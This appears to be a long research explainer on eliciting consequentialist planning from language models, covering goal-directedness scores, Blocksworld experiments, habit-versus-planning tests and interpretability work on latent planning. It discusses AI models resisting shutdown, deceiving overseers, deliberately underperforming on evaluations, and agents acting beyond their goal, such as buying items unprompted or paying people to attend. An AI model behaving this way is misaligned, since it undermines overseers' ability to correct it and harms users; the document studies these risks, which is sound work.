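# Eliciting consequentialist planning from language models on demand

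## What consequentialist planning is, and what eliciting it would mean

Consequentialist planning means predicting what each available action would lead to, comparing those outcomes with a goal, and taking the action whose outcome fits the goal best. People plan this way when they leave early to catch a train, and it is nearly all that chess programs do. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write text that looks like the product of such planning. Some of this text does come from planning, but some only imitates the form of plans in the model's training text. AI safety researchers care about the difference because much of what they fear from AI systems, such as resisting shutdown or deceiving the people in charge, makes sense only as a step toward some further outcome.

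A model might be able to plan but usually not do it. Getting it to plan on request would be an example of elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability or behaviour by changing its prompt, settings, internal numbers or training, or the program around it.

### Models, passes and scaffolds

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token takes one run of the network, called a forward pass, and the numbers the network computes during that run are called its activations. A paragraph takes a hundred or more passes. Each pass takes in the text so far, so it can use any intermediate result the model has already written. This is why a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action, can help with hard problems.

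A base model is trained only to predict text. Given the line "How do I fill a hall?", it may continue with four more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. A reasoning model is further trained to write long chains of thought before it answers. Both produce only text until someone builds a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and memory and calls it repeatedly, each time with the results of its last step. The model and scaffold together make an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act and directly affect the systems they connect to.

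The scaffold around a model can change how it behaves. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues against inferring an agent's behaviour from the bare model's answers to questions, because the two situations differ in inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. The paper presents this argument as preliminary, but if it is roughly right, a model that writes a good plan in a chat window may not follow one when it has tools.

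### The four parts of planning

Planning in this sense means having a goal, predicting what each option leads to, choosing an option by comparing those predictions with the goal, and revising the plan when an obstacle appears.

An unusually bare specimen appears in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026). The agent there has a list of candidate actions and a forward model, which is a component that predicts how its surroundings will change. It simulates each candidate for H steps: the action itself at the first step, then no further action. It throws out any candidate whose predicted course breaks a safety condition at any step, and if nothing survives, it defers. Among the survivors it picks the one with the highest predicted goal value, with a bonus for meeting the goal outright. Leaving out the bonus, the rule is

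a* = argmax V(a), over all candidates a that pass the safety check,

where V(a) is the predicted goal value of doing a. Revision comes from running the whole procedure again once the world has moved.

The predictions have to be about what an action would cause, not what usually accompanies it. For example, events with long queues outside tend to be full, but forming a queue will not fill a hall. *Outcome-Aware Agents* handles this with a wrapper around the forward model. The wrapper predicts the next moment as if nobody had acted, overwrites only the variables that the action sets, and continues the prediction from there. Comparing results with and without the wrapper shows whether a bad forecast came from mishandling the action or from a wrong picture of the world.

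Habit is the natural contrast to consequentialist planning. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes an agent with both. Its goal-directed controller proposes actions, predicts the next state after each, repeats the prediction to look further ahead, and scores the imagined futures against the goal. A habitual action, when triggered, joins the candidates and is scored like the rest. The same act can therefore come from habit or planning, and an observer who sees only the act cannot tell which.

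The word "consequentialist" for this kind of reasoning comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* describes a system as reasoning consequentially when it does X because it forecasts that X will lead to Y, an outcome it prefers. A program that has learned to play Pong may make no such forecast and simply repeat moves that won in the past, with no model of what each paddle movement would lead to. Arbital classes this as pseudoconsequentialism, together with natural selection, which produces web-spinning spiders without forecasting that webs will catch flies. Consequentialism and pseudoconsequentialism are hard to tell apart in a stable environment, but the difference becomes visible when the environment changes. For example, natural selection did not promptly adjust when humans started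 using birth control.

Language models are trained on text full of plans, so a model could produce a decent wedding schedule by much the same method as the Pong player. But Arbital also contains an opposing argument, that a system that imitates a human planner must represent planning somewhere inside itself. Both can be true, because shallow imitation may be enough to plan a wedding but fail on problems that nobody has written up.

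Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, thinks consequentialist planning can't be defined by behaviour alone, because practically any behaviour maximises some utility function. Ngo prefers to look at how the system thinks, and lists the six traits of self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility, each a matter of degree. A calculator probably has none of them. A GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, since it sends drivers around congestion. Ngo also remarks that highly intelligent agents, like humans, "may not always apply this ability" to plan, which is the premise of trying to elicit it.

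### The moral theory is something else

In ethics, consequentialism is the view that an action is right or wrong according to its results. It is usually contrasted with deontology, the view that actions should be judged by rules and duties. People who hold either view may plan ahead or act on habit. A strict deontologist, for example, can plan a year ahead to keep a promise.

Research on language models uses both senses, which causes some confusion. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) gave models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. The paper sorted the models' stated reasons into 16 types, half consequentialist ("save the most lives") and half deontological ("save the vulnerable"), and scored the mix from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist).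 Models that reasoned before deciding averaged 0.05, while those that decided first and explained afterwards averaged 0.23. In five of six pairs, the reasoning model leaned more consequentialist than a comparable ordinary model.

None of this measures planning, because the question states both outcomes, leaving nothing to forecast, and the task ends after one choice. But one finding still applies to planning, which is that consequentialist vocabulary in a model's text is poor evidence about how the model chose. Models that reasoned first gave less consequentialist reasons than models that decided first, yet when the groups were unequal in size, they saved the larger group more often (79% of the time, against 64%).

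### One request, three answers

Suppose somebody asks a model to "get 200 people to our event", six weeks before the date.

One answer is a list of tips, such as posting on social media, teaming up with local groups, and sending a reminder the day before. The tips may be good, but none of them depends on the figure 200 or the six weeks, and the list would be much the same for a village fete or a trade conference.

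Another answer works backward from the date. If 40% of the people who register for a free event stay at home, getting 200 people in the room takes about 333 registrations. If one invitation in twenty produces a registration, some 6,700 people need an invitation. The organiser's mailing list has 2,000 names, so the rest must come through partner organisations. Their newsletters fill up weeks ahead, so the organiser has to email them now. Arbital calls this backward chaining, which means starting from the outcome, asking what would bring it about, and repeating the question until the chain reaches something one can do today. The numbers are invented, but the plan depends on each of them. If the target were 50 people, for example, the mailing list would be enough.

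An agent can then carry out the plan. It writes to the partners and tracks registrations, and nine days before the event it learns that the venue has cancelled. The only hall free that evening seats 120. Using it would mean turning 80 people away; moving the event to Sunday would lose some registrants; running it twice in one evening would need the speaker's consent. The agent estimates attendance under each option, picks one, and revises every later step to match. A system that could not revise its plan would keep sending reminders with the old address.

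Planning also requires deciding how to weigh uncertain outcomes, which the tips don't address. Suppose a safe approach brings 150 people for certain, and a risky one gives an even chance of 80 or 200. If the goal is "at least 200", the risky approach is better, because it has a 50% chance of success and the safe one has none. If the goal is the highest average attendance, the safe approach is better, because the risky one averages only 140. Arbital notes that when forecasts are uncertain, a ranking of outcomes is not enough, and a coherent agent needs a utility function, which assigns a number to how good each outcome is. Anyone who asks for real planning therefore has to specify the goal more carefully than someone who asks for advice.

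### Horizon, breadth and the source of the goal

Disputes about whether a model "really plans" often mix up three different scales.

The horizon is the number of steps, or amount of time, between an action and the outcome by which the planner judges it. It is distinct from both the length of the finished product and the length of the plan. In a written debate with Yudkowsky in 2021, Ngo gave the example of a poem, which can end up highly polished even if its writer looks only a few words ahead. The agent in *Outcome-Aware Agents* looks H steps ahead but evaluates only a single action.

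Breadth concerns how much of the world counts as a possible means. A chess program that searches many moves ahead has a long horizon and a tiny domain. Arbital contrasts it with a person who makes a chess move to win a game, in order to win a tournament, in order to win prize money, in order to rent a car, in order to drive to the shop and buy milk. Yudkowsky's worry about danger is mostly about breadth. Strategies such as resisting shutdown or deceiving the programmers require both some consequentialism and some grasp of the domains involved, so a chess program has no use for them. But the event agent, if it has a company credit card, could already reach 200 by paying people to sit in the hall, or by advertising a speaker who has not agreed to come.

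The user, the developer, or in principle the model itself may set the goal. Ngo distinguishes the objective for which designers or evolution selected a system from any goal the system itself has. Insects, for example, maintain complex societies without understanding what their behaviour achieves.

In Yudkowsky's view, a planner is not much safer for working only on goals that other people give it. In the debate, Ngo proposed a system that takes a hypothetical situation and a goal and only writes out a plan. Yudkowsky granted that it might be somewhat less dangerous, but replied that it is "only one line of outer shell command away" from the frightening kind, since someone can give it the actual world as its hypothetical. Ngo maintained that there is a real difference in some cases, such as when a system outputs only a short, high-level description of its plan. Scaffolds have since supported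 part of Yudkowsky's point, because turning a model that writes plans into one that carries them out is now routine engineering. That does not show that the plan-writer was dangerous beforehand. And if *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* is right about scaffolds, adding one also changes how the model behaves, so the agent may be better or worse than its written plans suggest.

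In the same debate, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, argued for a more radical reading, in which consequentialism is a property of the plan rather than of the cognition that produced it. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples and then two apples for four oranges wastes an orange. On this reading, any plan that avoids such mistakes and reliably reaches a distant target is consequentialist, whoever or whatever came up with it. This is a reasonable way to think about how dangerous a finished plan is, but it is less useful for elicitation, where the question is whether a prompt or an intervention changed how the model arrives at its answer.

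### Dormant and unwritten planning

The word "latent" is also ambiguous, since writers use it for two unrelated properties. It can describe a dormant ability, which a model has but does not use unless something elicits it. Interpretability researchers use "latent planning" more narrowly, for planning that happens in the activations and never appears in the text, as opposed to explicit planning, which the model writes out.

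Planning can be dormant without being unwritten, and vice versa. Suppose a model answers the event request with tips, but works back from the date when the user adds "plan this properly". Its planning was dormant, but the model writes it out in full once prompted. Another model might compare venues in its activations every time, unprompted, and write down only the winner. Its planning is unwritten but not dormant. Better prompting may elicit dormant planning, while finding unwritten planning takes tools that read activations, or clever tests of behaviour.

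### What "on demand" requires

For planning to be available on demand, four things have to be true.

Eliciting consequentialist planning means changing how the model chooses its steps, not only how it describes them. A prompt that says "think about the consequences" will reliably produce sentences about consequences, so those sentences are weak evidence of such planning. A better test is to change something the plan should depend on, such as the target, the date or the no-show rate, and check whether the right steps change too.

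The planning must also happen reliably across tasks and phrasings. How reliably depends on who is using the method. A business would not build on one that works one time in ten, but that rate may be enough for someone with a harmful aim and unlimited retries.

To elicit planning on demand, the operator has to be able to choose the goal. A prompt that produces capable planning toward some other goal has elicited planning, but not on demand. The obvious test is to change the goal and check that the plan changes to match.

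Finally, the planning has to stop when the operator says so. This is hard because it conflicts with the capacity for revision that makes a planner useful. For an agent trying to fill the hall with 200 people, a cancelled venue and an order to call off the event are both obstacles. Soares compared an effective plan to a laser that refocuses through fog and corrects for mirrors in its path. People want the plan to correct for almost every disturbance, but not for their own attempts to switch it off or point it elsewhere. Soares considered this a very unnatural thing to ask for. Current models often stop when told, so the difficulty is not absolute, but the argument was about planners far stronger than those that existed in 2021.

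### Five claims at stake

The case that planning on demand matters for safety rests on five separate claims:

- **The ability exists.** Models can forecast outcomes and choose by them well enough to make a practical difference.
- **It often goes unused.** Given an ordinary request, a model uses less of this ability than it has.
- **Something can call it up.** A prompt, a search program, an intervention on the activations or some further training makes the model plan when it otherwise would not.
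- **Doing so pays.** The gain on real tasks is worth the extra time and computing.
- **Default behaviour therefore understates risk.** Someone who watches a model at its ordinary work sees less than what it could do once an operator asks for more.

The last claim depends on the first three. The fourth mostly affects how often the problem would come up. If planning weren't very profitable, few businesses would elicit it, though an attacker who needs it only once might accept the expense. The conclusion no longer holds if evaluators elicit the planning themselves before they judge the model.

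## The gap between a model's ability to plan and its use of that ability

A model that fails a planning task may lack the ability it needs, or may have it but not use it. The two failures look the same in a table of results, but a better prompt can fix only the second. An evaluator who mistakes the second for the first will underestimate the model.

Clinical neuropsychologists have the same problem with people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) points out that a low score on a memory test can reflect real impairment, but also poor concentration, refusal to engage or deliberate underperformance. Clinicians therefore look for evidence besides that score. For example, on a recognition test with two options per question, someone who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing. A score far below half suggests that the person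 knows the answers and is avoiding them.

An easy way to test whether a language model is using its full planning ability is to run it again at a higher effort setting. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) did this with models that navigate simulated buildings from written directions. Claude Fable 5 succeeded 68.3% of the time at default effort and 78% at maximum effort, so it probably had the ability to avoid some of its failures at default effort. However, the 78% comes from a single run of about 100 episodes, and more effort does not always help. GPT-5.6's success rate rose from 56% to 62% in one scaffold and fell from 60% to 55% in another.

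Evaluators can also overestimate a model by assuming that it can do a whole task because it can do the parts. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, reports that agents that satisfy most of the individual constraints on a plan frequently fail the plan as a whole. This is partly because errors compound, so an agent that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. To measure unused ability, evaluators therefore have to estimate how well the agent should do on the whole task, given its error rate on the parts, and compare that with how well it did.

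### A score for unused ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make this comparison. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and score it as

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (full-use return − random return).

The return is the total reward on the task. The random return is what an agent would get by choosing its actions at random, and the full-use return is the most an agent with this model's ability could get. A score of 1 means the model used its full ability, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the model's ability.

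Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and the model can learn the blocks' heights only by taking noisy measurements. The numbers here are invented. The tallest pair on the table would make an 18 cm tower, and a random pair makes 15 cm on average. Separate tests of how accurately the model measures predict that it should manage 17.5 cm. It builds a tower of 16.5 cm. Its score is

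(16.5 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6.

The tower is 1.5 cm short of the best one. The model's limited ability to measure accounts for 0.5 cm of that, and its failure to use the ability it had accounts for the other 1 cm. A clumsier model whose tests predict only 16.5 cm, and which builds 16.5 cm, scores 1, although the two towers are equally tall. Much of the earlier work on AI treated goal-directedness as roughly the same as doing well on the task, which would make these two models equally goal-directed.

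### The Blocksworld experiments

Everitt and colleagues ran their tests in Blocksworld, a simple environment in which an agent types commands to measure, pick up and stack blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The prompt explains that measurements are noisy and that the model may take as many as it likes. There were four main tasks:

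- Information Gathering: measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower.
- Cognitive Effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. The model only has to state its answer.
- Plan and Execute: solve the same puzzle and build the towers too. The environment replaces 20% of actions with random ones, and 20% of the time it adds an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia to its reply.
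- Combined: the same again, but the model has to measure the heights for itself.

They also tested the component skills separately: estimating one block's height, listing the possible arrangements, working out how tall an arrangement would be, choosing the best arrangement, and building a specified one. They then combined the results in a simulation. For the two-block tower, the simulation took each block's true height, added an error drawn at random from the model's own height-estimation errors, and picked the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. The full-use return was the average true height of the resulting towers over 10,000 runs. Because the simulation already includes the model's errors on the component skills, the compounding of those errors can't explain why a model falls short of the full-use return.

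The experiments tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as they were in March and April 2025. Each model attempted every task and subtask with 30 random seeds, using three, four and five blocks.

Most models did not fully use their ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall short on the two tasks that involved measuring, although the gap was small enough that it could have been noise.

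Much of the shortfall came from careless measurement. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when finding the heights was one step in a larger task than when finding a height was the whole task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then went ahead without taking them. The towers it built were not the best available. This is a clear example of an unused ability, since the model had described the better method itself.

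The results for tower building were different. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash built towers about as reliably within the larger task as in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built them almost perfectly in isolation but no better than the other models in the larger task, so they scored lower.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, this order also mostly matched the results of a persistence test, in which a 15-block tower collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues take this stability as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. That may be right, but eight models is a small sample, and three of the four tasks contain the same puzzle about dividing blocks.

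The gap can't be mainly due to models getting worse as a conversation gets longer. Everitt and colleagues tested this by taking the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time, in a single conversation at least as long as the full task. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the full task themselves. This suggests that models use some of their unused ability when someone else supplies the steps. Search programs that force a model to look ahead do roughly the same thing.

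### Asking the model to try harder

The simplest way to get a model to use more of its ability is to ask it to. Everitt and colleagues added a line to Gemini 2.0 Flash's system prompt on the Information Gathering task, telling it either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". The encouragement improved performance and the discouragement reduced it, most clearly with five blocks. But even with encouragement, the model performed far below what it would have achieved by fully using its abilities.

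This was one model on one task, with a vague instruction. Goal-priority prompts, which put one goal above all other considerations, are much stronger.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried encouragement on seven more recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated from Chinese. Some prompts ended by stressing how important it was to do well. Excluding ties, judges who couldn't see the prompts preferred the responses to these prompts 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was statistically clear in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The encouraged models also wrote longer essays, abstracts and incident reports, and the judges tended to favour longer texts, so length may explain part of the gain. Still, these models evidently don't do their best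 work by default. The experiment had no estimate of full use, so it can't show how much ability the encouraged models still left unused.

### Can the score be trusted?

Everitt and colleagues assume that a model comes closer to its full ability on a small subtask than on a large task. They argue that the results support this, because otherwise the models would have looked fully goal-directed. But the assumption may be only partly true. In one transcript of the height test, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three measurements, averaged them and submitted the answer, though nothing stopped it from taking more. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. For a block of about 9.5 cm, one measurement is typically off by 0.95 cm, the average of three by 0.55 cm, and the average of 25 by 0.19 cm. The test therefore recorded the care the model took, which may have been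 less than it was capable of.

Everitt and colleagues also use the number of measurements in this test as a sign of goal-directedness, which is in tension with using the test to establish ability. If a model underuses its ability on the subtask too, the full-use return is too low and the score too high. A score of 1 then means only that the model used its ability as fully on the large task as on the small one. If anything, this strengthens the main finding, because the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

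The measure could also err in the opposite direction, because no subtask tests whether the model can work out how the subtasks fit together, and a model that can't would score low because it lacks that ability. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that models nearly always had the right idea, such as measuring first and then comparing arrangements. But on the three tasks with the division puzzle, all the models needed a nudge before they reliably recognized that their first arrangement might not be the best, so the prompts already included a little elicitation.

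A model that measures only once may also be behaving as it was trained to. Developers may have trained it to give short answers and finish promptly, which would lead it to trade some precision for speed, but the score covers only the goal in the prompt. An operator who wants more precision still has something to gain by asking for it, so this matters less for elicitation.

*GDM paper*, a short review posted on GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the LessWrong forum, argues that the tasks leave little room to show whether later models are more goal-directed, because Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 already score above 95% and even GPT-4 scores above 70%. The review adds that the method needs tasks that split cleanly into subtasks, with a mathematical way to get from the parts to the whole, which rules out tasks like planning a wedding. The reviewer sees more promise in using the score to check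 other evaluations. If a model that is normally goal-directed suddenly scores low, either the evaluators haven't elicited its abilities properly or it is underperforming on purpose.

It is unclear whether results from stacking five blocks generalize to other tasks. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks across tens of domains, but nobody has done this. The failing they found, gathering too little information, does also appear in a much more realistic setting. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five frontier models chose batches of experiments on problems such as improving a protein or finding a catalyst. The models mentioned exploration in their reasoning text in 92% of cases, but the experiments they chose clustered around ones they had already seen and largely avoided the regions where the outcome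 was most uncertain.

Akke and colleagues call this a competence gap, meaning that the models set out to explore but are bad at it. The same could be true of the blocks, where a model might measure too little because it misjudges the value of another measurement. But misjudgment can't be the full explanation, because the same models measured more when they had nothing else to do. The competence gap also depends on context. When Akke and colleagues removed the record of past experiments from the prompt, the models explored again. This shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model lacks an ability or isn't using it. It doesn't prove that the models already had the ability, since spreading out is easier when there are no past experiments to cluster around.

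### Reasoning models

Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these models often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, which made systematic testing difficult. But this excludes the models trained to deliberate at length, and deliberation is much of what the tasks reward. The scores cover chat models from the spring of 2025, so they don't show whether the gap has since narrowed.

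As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published this score for current reasoning models. The experiments with effort settings and exhortations suggest that recent models still leave some ability unused by default. But neither experiment used subtasks to estimate how well a model would do if it used its full ability, so neither gives the size of the gap.

The study that comes closest to examining this gap is from February 2026 and uses GPT-OSS-20B, a small reasoning model whose weights OpenAI has published. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model's mistakes came from pursuing the goal badly or from a wrong picture of its surroundings. The model moved through grids to a goal square, one move at a time, with the whole grid visible as text. A move counted as correct if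 it lay on a shortest path.

The model made no wrong moves on fully open grids, but only 66.6% of its moves were correct in mazes with a single route between any two points. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time, so it can handle a subgoal that serves the main goal.

Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, which no longer had any use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another layout, two equally short paths led to the goal, one of them with a useless key on it. The model collected that key 67.3% of the time, while an agent with no preference would have done so about half the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect an association from the training data, since keys in games usually mean progress.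 If so, the model is partly acting out of something like habit, even when the goal is visible.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information out of a model's activations, to see how the model represented the grid. The best probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares. On average, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at locating walls. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the grid the probe decoded. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

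This is a clever way to separate the two, but luck could account for some of the 57.9%. On an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move could easily match the decoded grid by chance. In the mazes, where luck helps less, the figure was 37.4%. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one overall, which means the probe missed information that the model used. Altering the activations at the points and single layers where the probes worked did not change the model's moves, so there is no proof yet that the decoded map drives behaviour.

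Further probes were used to predict the model's upcoming moves from its activations. The best of these predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before the model had reasoned, and 66.5% from activations afterwards. But the activations from before the reasoning were better for predicting the next five moves in a row, with an accuracy of 7.3%, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Written reasoning seems to make the model's next move clearer in its activations but its longer route less clear, which would be unexpected if reasoning simply meant more planning.

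Arghal and colleagues also tried hiding parts of the grid until the model came near them. GPT-OSS-20B often doubled back pointlessly or walked towards known dead ends, and raising its reasoning effort didn't help. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, showed the same faults. It focused on its current position and hardly considered where it had already been. Arghal and colleagues dropped the hidden grids from the main study because they couldn't tell whether the models lacked the ability or weren't using it. Several stronger generations of models have come out since.

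### Telling planning from habit

Even a perfect score on the block tasks could come from habit rather than planning. Psychologists who study animals distinguish the two with a test called outcome devaluation. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make it dislike the food by pairing the food with an injection that makes the rat ill. The rat stops pressing if it was doing so to get the food, but continues if it was acting out of habit. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes how extensively trained animals often continue.

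A good test of planning changes what the actions lead to, for example by adding an obstacle, as well as the value of the outcome. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that an animal might have stored what usually follows each action without being able to work out anything new. Such an animal would pass the devaluation test, because it would stop heading for food it no longer liked. But if someone blocked its usual route, its stored predictions would be wrong until it learned new ones.

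Both tests are easy to run on the event agent. If the organiser cuts the target from 200 people to 50, a planner drops the emails to partner organisations, which it no longer needs. If the partners' newsletters have already closed to submissions, a planner looks for another way to reach the same number of people. An agent following a routine sends the emails in both cases.

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through household chores, science experiments and online shopping, and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agents could still see what they had done so far, and the prompt allowed them to ask the user a question. GPT-5.6-Sol, running at high reasoning effort, took an ordinary action anyway in 81.3% of its responses in the household setting, 36.7% in the science setting and 94.6% in the shopping setting.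 In the household setting, the rate was 99.7% when the history suggested an obvious next step and 28.9% when a real choice remained open.

Acting without a known goal can be reasonable, since some actions are useful whatever the goal turns out to be, but buying something is harder to justify. In one case Qwen3.5-Plus noted that nobody had stated the goal, inferred from its earlier selection of grey curtains that grey must have been a requirement, and bought them.

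While fine-tuning smaller open models on records of agents at work, Liu and colleagues also tested them by swapping the task for one that made the next recorded action wrong. In most settings, the models took the recorded action more often as fine-tuning went on. One model correctly restated its new task, putting two phones in a safe, and then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Prompting a model to repeat its goal may therefore do little to improve its choices. The swap tests planning better than the blank because it has a right answer, but Liu and colleagues did not try it on GPT-5.6-Sol.

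Some models also stick with a goal after a better one becomes available. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro did this about as much as people do, while other models varied from one extreme to the other.

Zhou and Ackerman varied the value of the outcome directly. They first ranked outcomes, such as different policies, by having each model choose between pairs of them. They then told the model that if its essay or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of its ranking. Judges preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. This is not quite a test of devaluation, because the instruction to write well stayed the same throughout, and the models may have treated the sponsor as fiction.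 They did respond to some consequences, since their work got worse when success would fund something harmful. But an instruction to try harder clearly affected their work far more than the prospect of an outcome they had ranked highly.

The two-step task, a subtler test from psychology, needs no change of goal. A player chooses between two options, A and B. Each leads to its own room 70% of the time and to the other's room 30% of the time, and the rooms may contain treasure. Suppose the player picks A, lands in B's room by chance and finds treasure there. A player acting from habit picks A again because it was followed by a reward, while a planner switches to B because it is more likely to lead back to that room. *CogBench* (2024) includes this task among its psychology experiments for language models, and *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) had already found that GPT-3,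 a very weak model by today's standards, chose like a planner.

GPT-3's planner-like choices on the two-step task are limited evidence that it plans. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), a network trained with a method that builds no explicit model of its environment also came to choose like a planner. It may have learned to plan internally, or it may have learned some rule that gives the same answers on this task, and we can't tell which from its choices alone. GPT-3's choices are even harder to interpret because psychologists had been publishing papers on the task since 2011, and some of those may have been in its training text.

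Schulz and Scheuber also argue that the devaluation test is so simple that an agent can pass it in many ways. They propose training one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, making the reward worthless, and then watching both without feedback so that neither can relearn during the test. If only the copy trained at length keeps responding, that suggests habit. Silencing the pathway inside the network that links the cue to the response is more informative. If the agent's behavior then depends on the reward's value again, habit had been overriding its planning. This works only if researchers can find such a pathway and distinguish it from whatever does the planning.

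## Planning that a model does without writing it down

Researchers often can't tell planning from habit by testing a model's behaviour, so some look for latent planning directly in the model's activations. Experiments since 2025 show that language models do some latent planning. Researchers disagree about how much, and nearly all the evidence concerns plans of a few words or a few steps.

### What would count as evidence

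The easiest experiment is to train a probe to predict a word that the model hasn't written yet. This often works, but it is weak evidence of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many numbers ahead, even though the model only has to add two each time. Probes also sometimes pick up information that the model never uses.

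Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions. Something in the model's activations must represent the later word and cause the model to write it, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also shape the words in between so that the later word fits, which they call backward planning. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would have written "is" whatever the capital was, so this is forward planning without backward planning.

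Backward planning is the part that resembles consequentialist planning, because the model chooses its present words for what they will lead to. It is still a limited form, since a model can meet both conditions without comparing possible endings.

### The rabbit and the habit

Researchers at Anthropic reported the best-known case in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that each tend to stand for one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.

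In an example of backward planning, the middle of the line changed along with the end, since "like a starving" makes sense before "rabbit" but not before "habit". The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" while the model was writing couplets from 25 other poems, and 70% of the lines ended with the inserted word. However, they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method misses some plans or the model doesn't always make one.

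A model can write a good rhyme without planning it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The model continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No group of features met their criteria for planning, which are close to Hanna and Ameisen's. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write the final word. It seems to have chosen a word that rhymed and also suited the compulsion in "had to grab".

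The same small model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. The correct Python command has a comma after the list's name, then an instruction containing the number 1, which is how Python refers to the second item. The 1 comes eight tokens after the comma. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed features for "1" before the comma, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. Elsewhere the model improvised, and it could switch between planning and improvising from one token to the next in the same program.

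### "An accountant"

The simplest case of backward planning in English is the choice between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen gave models the words "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", and a model must anticipate the noun to get "an" right.

They tested five open Qwen-3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a network). All of them did well when the right word was "a", which is much more common than "an". Only the largest also did well when the right word was "an", getting it more than 80% of the time. The two smallest always wrote "a". The smaller models made these mistakes even though they could work out what was coming. In a similar test with numbers, models could calculate that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

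Interventions confirmed that the anticipated noun influenced the choice of article. When the researchers switched off the features for "accountant", models that had been writing "an" got worse at it. When they multiplied those features by five in models that had failed, performance on "an" improved drastically, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. So these mid-sized models had a dormant ability to plan one word ahead, which the researchers elicited by strengthening activations that had been too weak.

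Hanna and Ameisen report that the same mechanism appears with "is 1 dog left", which is clearly more than one word. They use this to answer the possible objection that "an accountant" is in effect a single long word, so there's nothing to plan.

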